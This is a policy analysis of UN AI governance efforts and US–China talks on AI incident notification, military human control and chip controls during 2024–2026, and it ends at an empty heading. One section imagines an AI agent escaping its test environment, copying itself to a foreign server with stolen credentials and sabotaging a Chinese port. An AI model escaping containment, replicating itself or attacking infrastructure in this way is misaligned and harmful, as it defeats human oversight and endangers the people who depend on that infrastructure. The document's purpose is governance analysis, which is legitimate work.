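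Outsiders have little information about the safety of companies' AI models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. The Panel is in a weaker position than those experts because it can't rely on any government's legal powers. Its account of Anthropic's Mythos, for example, draws mainly on what Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published. American officials can see more. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give them up to 30 days' access to a model before release, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

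The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Its members plan to publish briefs before then on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well existing governance measures work. They have left the list open, but so far it does not include loss of control or cyberattacks.

### The Global Dialogue

The body for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on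 AI Governance*, the two-hour sessions on opportunities and on the divide ran at the same time, so a country with one delegate had to choose between them.

Before the meeting, the organizers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is good evidence that forums of states shift their focus toward development because their members want them to. The governments' ranking is understandable, since a government without reliable electricity has more pressing problems than an AI agent escaping human control in California. But it means that the gravest risks have to compete for time with topics most members would rather discuss.

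The meeting produced a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. Delegates saw promise in AI if countries build the capacity to use it, wanted investment to close the divides, and wanted protection for human rights and children. They also agreed that nobody can govern AI alone and that the UN is a good place to meet. None of the four areas covers what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model. Civil society participants had asked for the summary to include red lines, including a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

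China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on the AI divide, calling China an "advocate, promoter, and pioneer" of capacity building and asking everyone to uphold the UN as the main channel. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, he hoped for a secure and reliable future but named no particular danger. China made a more practical contribution that week at a summit of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organizations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to test large models. If foreign laboratories join, the effort could provide some of the common testing that the Panel found missing.

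States can attend the Dialogue without agreeing to anything, and companies don't have to attend. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly intended the Dialogue to meet yearly, but participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that its current mandate covers only that one further session.

### What Washington has said

On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the American think tank CSIS. In the same debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", an obvious reference to American chip controls,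 and called for rules based on international consensus. Kratsios was the only speaker to oppose multilateral governance.

Washington let the Assembly create the Panel by consensus in August 2025. But in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the members and objected strongly to the Panel's existence, Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations record. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026). A week later, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

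The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to Geneva, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Sending an adviser let Washington follow the discussion without giving it much weight.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules could still accept strict American ones. He probably said "globalist", since *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*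 (Anadolu Agency, 2026) also uses that word.

In the same speech Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to China's account of his meeting with Xi that day, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though without any specific safety mechanism. The administration has therefore changed its tone about the danger since Kratsios's speech, but not about the forum for addressing it. Chinese officials who hope a serious incident will persuade Washington to work through the UN should not count on it.

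Beijing's enthusiasm for the UN is one reason the forum is less attractive to Washington. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that international bodies favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence. But the United States does join groups it leads. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on technology supply chains.

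American companies have been more willing than their government to work with the UN. Microsoft and Meta spoke at the Dialogue's launch, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency set up in July 2026. The companies could give the Panel evidence that Washington would not. But they could stop whenever it became inconvenient, and a UN body could threaten them with nothing worse than bad publicity.

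### Misuse and loss of control

Governments have two chances to stop a criminal or terrorist from misusing a powerful model. Before release, a developer can test the model and hold it back or add safeguards, and the developer's home government can require this. For the strongest models, that government is the United States or China, which has weeks or months to act. After release, a company can cut off users of a model that runs on its own servers. The United Nations Panel judges that the company has almost no ability to prevent misuse of a downloadable model, because anyone can retrain a copy to remove the safeguards.

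The work then falls to many more governments, and a broad forum can help them. A terrorist with a recipe for a pathogen still needs materials, and companies in many countries sell made-to-order DNA. If Washington and Beijing made their own suppliers check each order, the buyer would look for a supplier elsewhere. The Panel also found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so testers in Addis Ababa may find failures that testers in San Francisco miss. The Panel says that how much AI raises the biological danger is still poorly understood, and a body with members from every region is a reasonable place to settle that question.

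Loss of control is a harder case for the UN. There may be only hours to act once an agent has escaped, so prevention has to happen while the company is building and testing the system. Foreign governments could in principle refuse to buy a model that lacks test results, but this gives them no influence over a model that a company uses only internally. According to estimates the Panel cites, AI already writes 75 percent of developers' new code, so a system may do a lot of work before anyone outside the company sees it.

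A UN rule that China followed and the United States ignored would still remove some of the danger, since any careless developer could cause an accident. Beijing would be reluctant to accept such a rule, because one that slowed only China would confirm its suspicions about safety rules. A forum without Washington can therefore improve shared understanding of loss of control, but it can do little to change how American developers behave.

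### Military escalation and weak defences

The General Assembly limited both UN bodies to the "non-military domain", so neither may discuss military uses of AI. The Panel interpreted this strictly and left out chemical and biological misuse where it has a military side. At the opening in Geneva, António Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI and warned about "killer robots", according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But such weapons are a matter for separate UN talks, held under a convention on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any of the large military powers can block a result.

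A forum of 193 states would be too slow to respond to a crisis between two militaries, but it can help beforehand by making some practices disreputable. If nearly every government said that no machine should decide to launch a nuclear weapon, a general who proposed letting one do so would face more opposition at home. This effect would be slow and uncertain, and it would be stronger with American support.

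The opposite is true of harm in countries with weak defences. These countries rely on foreign software and have few people to repair it, so the Panel considers them disproportionately exposed to misuse. Some of the harm can also occur without an attacker. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. Such errors could kill a patient whose doctor relied on the translation.

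Progress at the frontier can also make these countries less safe for a time. Using advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers can learn from every published fix where the old flaw was. A bank in Frankfurt may install the fix that night, while a ministry with two technicians could take months. Governments can pay for and train more technicians without American consent. The people who need this help also asked for capacity building, so this safety problem fits the UN's usual agenda. But of the four risks, this one is the least likely to cause a worldwide disaster.

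### An escaped agent, from the first day to the first year

Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent on hacking exercises. The agent escapes through a flaw in its test environment and uses stolen credentials to run a copy of itself on a server in Indonesia. From there it breaks into the computers of the port of Ningbo, in eastern China, and locks files needed to operate the cranes. The breach at Hugging Face showed that the first part is plausible.

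The table compares what the UN, WAICO and a direct US–China channel could contribute. It assumes that WAICO is working by then.

| | UN | WAICO | Direct channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Contact details for cyber officials in other governments | A quick introduction to Indonesian officials | Word from Washington on whose agent it is and how to stop it |
| First month | A possible Panel brief, based on whatever evidence becomes public | Warnings and repairs for other members' ports | Exchange of records and of the flaws the agent used |
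| First year | A common definition of an incident; a resolution on the duty to warn | Shared reporting conditions for companies that sell to members | Agreed standards for isolating agents during tests |

In the first hours, the port's engineers see an attack from an Indonesian address. Chinese investigators can ask their Indonesian counterparts to shut down the server without going through the UN or WAICO, because national cyber emergency teams already contact one another through a professional association called FIRST. Shutting down the server stops one copy of the agent but doesn't reveal who sent it. By evening, the investigators have found traces of an American model in the port, which matters to China's navy as well as its trade.

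At that point Chinese commanders need to hear from the US government whether this is an attack. The UN's directory of cyber contacts, which governments set up in 2024, would help a Chinese official find the right number in Washington, but nobody there has to answer. A direct channel adds people who expect the call and have permission to talk. Even if the company has told Washington nothing, the call from Beijing prompts US officials to start investigating.

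Over the following month, American officials have to convince Beijing that it was an accident. Indonesia can supply evidence from a server that neither power controls. Its investigators might show that the commands came from the company's test machines, faster than any human operator could send them. Their ability to do this may depend on training they received years earlier, possibly from WAICO or the UN. The Panel could write its brief, but it would first have to decide whether a port that also serves warships falls within the non-military domain.

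Within a year, Washington and Beijing could agree on how companies must isolate AI agents during tests. This is the change most likely to prevent another loss of control, and it depends on the government with authority over the company. The agreement would also be fragile, because either side could abandon it in a dispute over chips. A UN General Assembly resolution would do less but last longer. It could declare that any state whose company loses control of an agent must warn the states at risk. The resolution would pass even if Washington voted against it, though Washington could then ignore it.

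The UN would be well suited to defining what counts as an AI incident. Tanner and colleagues note that even California and New York have had to coordinate their definitions, because incident reports that use different methods are hard to compare. WAICO's members could then require every company that sells to them to report incidents in the agreed form. An American company with customers in Indonesia and Brazil might comply regardless of Trump's view of international rules.

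In this comparison, the direct channel is more useful on the first day partly because the victim is Chinese. If the agent had stopped cranes in Jakarta instead, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped anyone there.

### The case for going ahead without Washington

Downloadable models give the UN's supporters their best argument. The United States and China lead today, but the United Nations Panel also lists developers of such models in France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Nobody can recall a model after release, and users anywhere can alter it. As methods improve, more countries will be able to build systems as capable as those that worry Washington and Beijing now. An agreement between two governments about today's strongest models could be out of date within a few years, while a forum that included every state would not need new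 members each time another country caught up.

The argument is sound about the long run, but action is still needed first where the strongest models appear. If an American or Chinese company tests a model properly and decides not to publish it, other countries don't have to contain it. Participants in the Brookings discussion similarly doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, including the response to incidents with open-weight models.

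Supporters can also argue that norms outlast governments. American policy had reversed by July 2026, but the civil society participants in Geneva still cited the American-drafted resolution of 2024 when they asked for red lines. The Panel's members serve until 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next American president takes office, so the Panel would already be running if the new administration were friendlier.

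American conduct also shows how weak such norms can be. CSIS notes that in 2019 and 2020, under Trump, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. In his second term, Trump rejected global governance altogether. The texts his first administration had agreed to did not bind him. His successor could return to them, but that would help only if the worst accident had not already happened.

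A third argument is that about a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters lies outside the United States and China. That share is small for training a rival to the leading models, but it is plenty for running an escaped agent or altering a downloaded model. The governments that host those data centres can require operators to check who their customers are and can switch off a machine when another country asks. Washington and Beijing can't order these governments to do so, and governments are more likely to cooperate under rules they helped to write.

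Some of these countries also have influence over frontier AI development. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies at least 80 percent of the world's machines for printing the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes a similar share of those chips. In theory, their governments could make safety a condition of supply, and neither the United States nor China could ignore that. But Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and Beijing would never agree to give it one. Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in the summer of 2026, and the Netherlands joined the group, so for now the countries with the most leverage over the chip supply are using it in a forum that Washington runs.

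## What direct talks with Washington have produced

A direct channel helps in a crisis only if Washington agrees to set it up and responds when Beijing uses it. Chinese commentators who distrust the United States expect it to use safety talks to hold China back. Those who favour direct talks think even rivals can reach narrow agreements. Both views can now be checked against the record of government talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed in September 2026 after a gap of more than two years.

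### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and Biden met near San Francisco. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that Yang's department manages relations with Washington, while the ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance. It interpreted the choice of Yang's department as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety.

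This fits the Carnegie Endowment's account, in which the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. But that account slightly overstates the contrast, because Yang's delegation, though led by a diplomat, included officials who could discuss testing. They came from the science ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry, which together make much of China's policy for AI companies.

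After the talks, the Americans called them "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". "Candid" is usually diplomatic language for open disagreement. The American delegates complained about the misuse of AI, particularly by China, which Geopolitechs took to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese delegates protested against American restrictions on their AI industry.

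Beijing used its first direct talks with Washington partly to promote the UN. The Chinese delegates repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that rules should rest on broad consensus. The Americans avoided words such as "rules" and "standards" and would say only that "global consensus" mattered.

The two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, that it needs global governance, and that they should keep talking. Geopolitechs called this a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered it a success that the two sides had sat down calmly when relations were so tense. It expected a second round, which came 28 months after the first.

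The same author wrote that, aside from concerns about containment, Chinese officials and companies had little confidence that Washington wanted to regulate AI or was able to. Chinese companies already had to watermark AI content, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations, while the United States relied on voluntary commitments by companies and a presidential order that the next president might cancel. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

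### The nuclear understanding

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

In Lima, the United States repeated a nuclear promise it had made with Britain and France in 2022. Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly asked China and Russia to match it in early May 2024, so China's agreement was what was new in Lima. Two months before Lima, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document that about sixty countries supported and that included human control over nuclear weapons. The Seoul document covered many other subjects, so Beijing may have objected to something else in it. Still, China affirmed the nuclear principle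 with Washington soon after declining to do so in a larger group, which is unexpected given its UN-first policy.

The understanding required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to let software decide on a launch. It did not define "human control" or address Qi Haotian's worry about a commander who approves a faulty program's output. Officials would have had to settle the definition in later meetings, but China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Experts from the two governments therefore had no regular forum in which to develop the nuclear principle.

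### From Lima to Beijing

The two governments held no AI talks in the rest of Biden's term or the first twenty months of Trump's, partly because the new administration opposed limits on American AI companies. Scholars from Tsinghua and Brookings kept meeting in the meantime. Trump and Xi mainly discussed trade in Busan in October 2025, although the Chinese account listed AI among possible areas of cooperation.

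AI featured more prominently when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. CGAIG noted that the meeting also promoted the idea of "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi uses the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade, so it can easily describe nearly any agreement.

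The main result on AI from Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing was a promise of talks. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a set of expert comments, described progress on science and technology as uneven and the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Another four months passed before officials met to discuss an incident alert.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

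Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19–20 September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The two governments later spoke of a "next" meeting in November, which suggests they counted the September talks as the first round of a new dialogue.

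In Geneva in 2024, officials responsible for security and technology spoke for the United States. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent did, while also negotiating on tariffs and having suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies that summer. Bessent can reach the president and make decisions, which a State Department envoy often cannot. But because he handles trade as well as AI, either side can more easily exchange a concession on AI safety for one on soybeans.

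The proposed warning system suited Trump's position because it would not slow AI development. The Associated Press reported that he had resisted calls for a slowdown because he thought it would help China catch up. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, noted that American officials announced the plan before the two presidents had met. The paper appeared on 25 September, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI.

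The agreement appeared a few hours later, shortly before midnight in Washington, in the White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing did not comment at first, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). About six hours after the American announcement, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a short confirmation, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

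The table compares what each government said about the September agreements. It draws on the reports already named, as well as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
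|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Scope | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Expected agenda | Checks before release, human authority over consequential decisions, incident alerts (from Bessent) | No specific items |
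| Military crises | Faster work on crisis communications | A memorandum on communicating in crises and preventing them |

The accounts match on substance, which makes September the best-documented step since Lima. The clearest difference is that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese state news agency did not use the term. AI researchers generally reserve it for systems far more capable than people. The difference would matter only if an official later argued that the agreement did not cover a malfunction in an ordinary program.

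The difference over the agenda may matter more. Bessent named subjects where an agreement could change what companies do, such as checks on advanced systems before release. Beijing publicly committed only to discussing risks and benefits, which could include almost anything. Xiao Qian had complained before the summit that China's lack of a clear agenda let Washington choose many of the topics, and the September accounts support her view.

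Chinese and foreign observers disagreed about how much the visit achieved. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The Manila Times report described the visit as having more "pomp than substance". Wang's reading depends on the working-level contacts taking place, and the next AI meeting was due within about two months.

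### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent describes the incident channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November, EconoTimes reported, the two governments had not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private, but companies would also need to know the rules so they could tell their government about incidents it should report.

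Setting thresholds is difficult because AI incidents vary. Bessent's description could cover the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal, since the model was American. But OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, and American officials might see no reason to tell Beijing. Chinese officials would want to know, because the next agent might get into a Chinese ministry's systems.

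A different problem arises if criminals in a third country alter a downloadable Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. The developer in Hangzhou may know nothing about the attack, and Beijing could reasonably deny that the altered copy is still a Chinese model. Counting such cases would require the two governments to report misuse by strangers, but excluding these cases would leave out one of the dangers that Bessent gave as a reason for the talks.

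The threshold also has to suit the people who answer. If it is too low, they will get so many notices about minor faults that they stop paying attention, but if it is too high, the first message may arrive after the damage is obvious. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These could help officials learn which faults are routine, though Chan warns that distrust could hinder the exchanges.

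Staffing is partly a matter of authority, because whoever receives an alert must be able to wake someone who can order a power company to disconnect a server or tell a commander to wait. The Treasury has led for the Americans, but it does not defend networks or command troops. In China, an alert could concern the Foreign Ministry, the internet regulator or the armed forces.

The US and Chinese defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but it did not work when they needed it in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined as part of Beijing's protest against the shooting. An AI incident could begin the same way, with one government angry about what the other's system has done. The memorandum on military crises that China's Foreign Ministry mentioned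 in September could help, but the ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

The steps that follow an alert are the least developed part. The sender might have to shut the system down, hand over logs or answer questions. The recipient might have to delay retaliation for a few hours or keep technical details secret. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore look like an attack even after one side had reported it.

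The Soviet and American governments took years to answer similar questions. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified equipment and cable routes but not which events required a message. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open centres to exchange notices about missile launches and other military activities. Beijing and Washington could move faster by borrowing from these texts, although a runaway AI agent is harder to define than a nuclear detonation.

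### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November while attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026) presented the trip mainly as an economic success. The day after the meeting, Bessent described the agreement on AI and counted it among the trip's major achievements. The next table compares his CNBC interview, as carried by AsiaOne, with China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

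| Subject | Bessent | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI always remains under human control |
| Status | Both presidents agreed | Xi said the two countries should ensure it |
| Military limit | No autonomous AI for major military actions | No mention of military AI |
| Other AI risks | The US lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models | The two sides should improve communication and coordination on safety |
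| Chips | The H200 remains the best chip China can buy; remote access is curtailed | No mention of chips; both sides should address each other's trade concerns |
| Follow-up | No AI mechanism | An action plan for the relationship as a whole, with no AI mechanism |

Bessent gave two versions of the military limit. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being. The first version would require a person to take part each time an air-defence system chose a target, whereas the second would let a human approve an operation and leave many of the later decisions to software. Both countries' armed forces are buying drones and defences that have to react quickly, so the second version is probably closer to what their commanders could accept.

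The Lima understanding covered fewer weapons but set a stricter requirement. Biden and Xi spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by watching a screen or pressing a button when a program prompts them. The Chinese account of Shenzhen contains no sentence that Washington could cite if Beijing denied next year that it had accepted any limit on conventional weapons.

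Bessent may still have been right. Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control would logically include military AI, and presidents often agree on more than they publish. The Chinese authorities may have wanted to leave a promise about the armed forces out of a short press account. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Until they do, the pledge gives officers in either army no new instructions.

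It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue agreed in September took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a separate date for it two days before the presidents met. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview describes a session of the dialogue or reports any agreement on pre-release checks. Officials may have met without publicity, which could have been useful if experts took part. The governments may instead have let the presidents' conversation replace the round, though that conversation could not have settled how to test a model.

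Xi and Trump also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The three agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin himself played it down, describing its aims as modest and compliance as voluntary. Sun Chenghao's plan to extend the Lima principle to the other nuclear powers would need Russian agreement, and the promised dialogue could be a place to seek it.

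### Chip controls

Washington and Beijing disputed chip controls at Geneva and again at Shenzhen. Advanced chips let a developer train larger models and run more copies of them, so Washington treats the chips as both a military and a commercial asset. This dispute makes cooperation harder even if both governments are sincere about safety.

The timing of US export controls has made matters worse. Washington tightened them in October 2023, a month before the San Francisco meeting that led to the Geneva talks, and again on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and munitions.

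On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. Renting lets Chinese developers use hardware they cannot import. Data centres in other countries will also lose some customers because of the restrictions, which gives Beijing a new example of American policy affecting the economies of third countries.

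Xi promoted cooperation on AI before the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Trump arrived amid a dispute over new chip curbs and spying allegations connected with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had not discussed the allegations. The chip dispute remained unresolved despite a brief hug and much public warmth (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship.

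On chips, Washington has little to offer that Beijing would value. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If demand is that low, a larger quota of H200s would not secure much cooperation on safety. China would presumably want better chips or an end to the controls, and the November measures moved in the opposite direction.

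The dispute also weakens the incentive to use the incident channel. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead because attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who reported an accident with a Chinese model would give Washington another argument for restrictions. The official might still report a disaster the Americans were about to discover anyway. A near miss, in which an agent escaped and engineers caught it in time, would be easier to keep quiet, though other developers could learn a lot from it.

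One remedy would be for Washington to promise not to use reports from the channel as grounds for sanctions or export controls. Aviation authorities in many countries offer limited protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, because fewer mistakes would be reported otherwise. A similar promise between governments would be hard to enforce, since Washington could claim to have learned of the danger elsewhere. But it would address the main reason a Chinese official might stay silent.

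Chip controls have not prevented the two governments from meeting. Xi and Biden met a month after the restrictions of October 2023, and Xi received Trump three days after new restrictions in 2026. The controls have more visibly limited what the governments agree to. Neither has publicly agreed to share test results or accept a common rule for releasing powerful models, which would both require more trust than setting up a telephone line.

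### How the Chinese predictions have fared

The distrustful side predicted that Washington would use safety talks to set terms for China and preserve the American lead. Much of what the Americans did fits this prediction. They proposed the incident channel, named the subjects for November, announced a new name for the technology, and tightened chip controls just before the presidents met. Bessent openly says the lead is worth keeping.

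The agreements, however, do not support the prediction. The nuclear understanding, the incident channel and the military pledge all apply equally to both countries. None of them slows a Chinese developer or gives American inspectors access to a Chinese laboratory. Washington has imposed its restrictions through its own export laws, which it could have done without any talks. China has not yet had to give up anything important in return for taking part, though this is partly because the agreements require so little of either country.

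The prediction will face a harder test if the dialogue takes up checks before release. An American proposal might treat models above some level of hacking skill as too dangerous to publish. American companies, which sell access to most of their best models, could accept such a rule more easily than Chinese companies that give theirs away. The rule would burden China more even if both governments sincerely wanted to stop criminals.

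Advocates of direct talks predicted modest steps where interests clearly overlap, and the record fits this prediction better. Xiao and Cai asked for incident notices, and the two governments agreed in September to exchange them. Zhao Minghao's advice to keep subjects separate has also worked to a limited extent, since the dispute over chips did not stop the presidents from discussing human control.

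Events have given less support to their ideas about preparation. Xiao wanted both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington ignored this condition in November and the presidents met anyway, so a meeting did not depend on it. Progress may have, but one case is not enough to tell. Sun thought that the two sides were not ready for substantive military talks and should first study where AI enters each step of a decision. Instead, the presidents, or at least Bessent, announced a broad principle without any publicly known study of this kind, which may be why neither government has explained what the principle means.

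Washington has kept to its position on human control much more consistently than to its rules for AI companies. Those rules changed as soon as Trump replaced Biden, as Chinese experts had feared in 2024. The United States promised human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, repeated the promise with China in 2024, and under Trump claimed to have extended it to major military operations. A Chinese official would therefore have reason to trust American promises on military communication more than those on company regulation.

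No one has shown that the talks have made an accident less likely. Their main result so far is that, after Lima and September, officials in both countries can work on nuclear command and incident alerts without having to argue that the subject is acceptable. That permission matters in China, where contacts with Americans need approval from superiors, but it is less useful if the officials do not meet.

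Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Trump has said that Xi will come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade will probably take up much of their time, because they extended a tariff truce by only two months in September and have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The missing details of the incident channel are simpler to settle. The two governments could name the offices that will answer, publish a first list of reportable incidents and set a date for the experts to meet without making any decision about chips.

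## Whether one route has displaced the other

Between May 2024 and September 2026, China sponsored a UN resolution, published two action plans and founded an international organization, but held no official AI talks with the United States. A critic could conclude that China's work at the UN and in the Global South crowded out efforts to reduce risk directly with Washington. Chinese experts rarely argue this in public. The magazine article *MAD problem* (2026) comes close, noting that China publicly supports global governance of AI but "has so far resisted detailed discussions with America". In the same article, Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that Beijing voices its safety concerns mainly to make the Americans look bad.

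If the critics are right, talks with Washington should become rarer as multilateral work grows, and any remaining talks should give safety lower priority. Beijing should also decline American offers, arguing that the subject belongs at the UN.

### Checking the predictions

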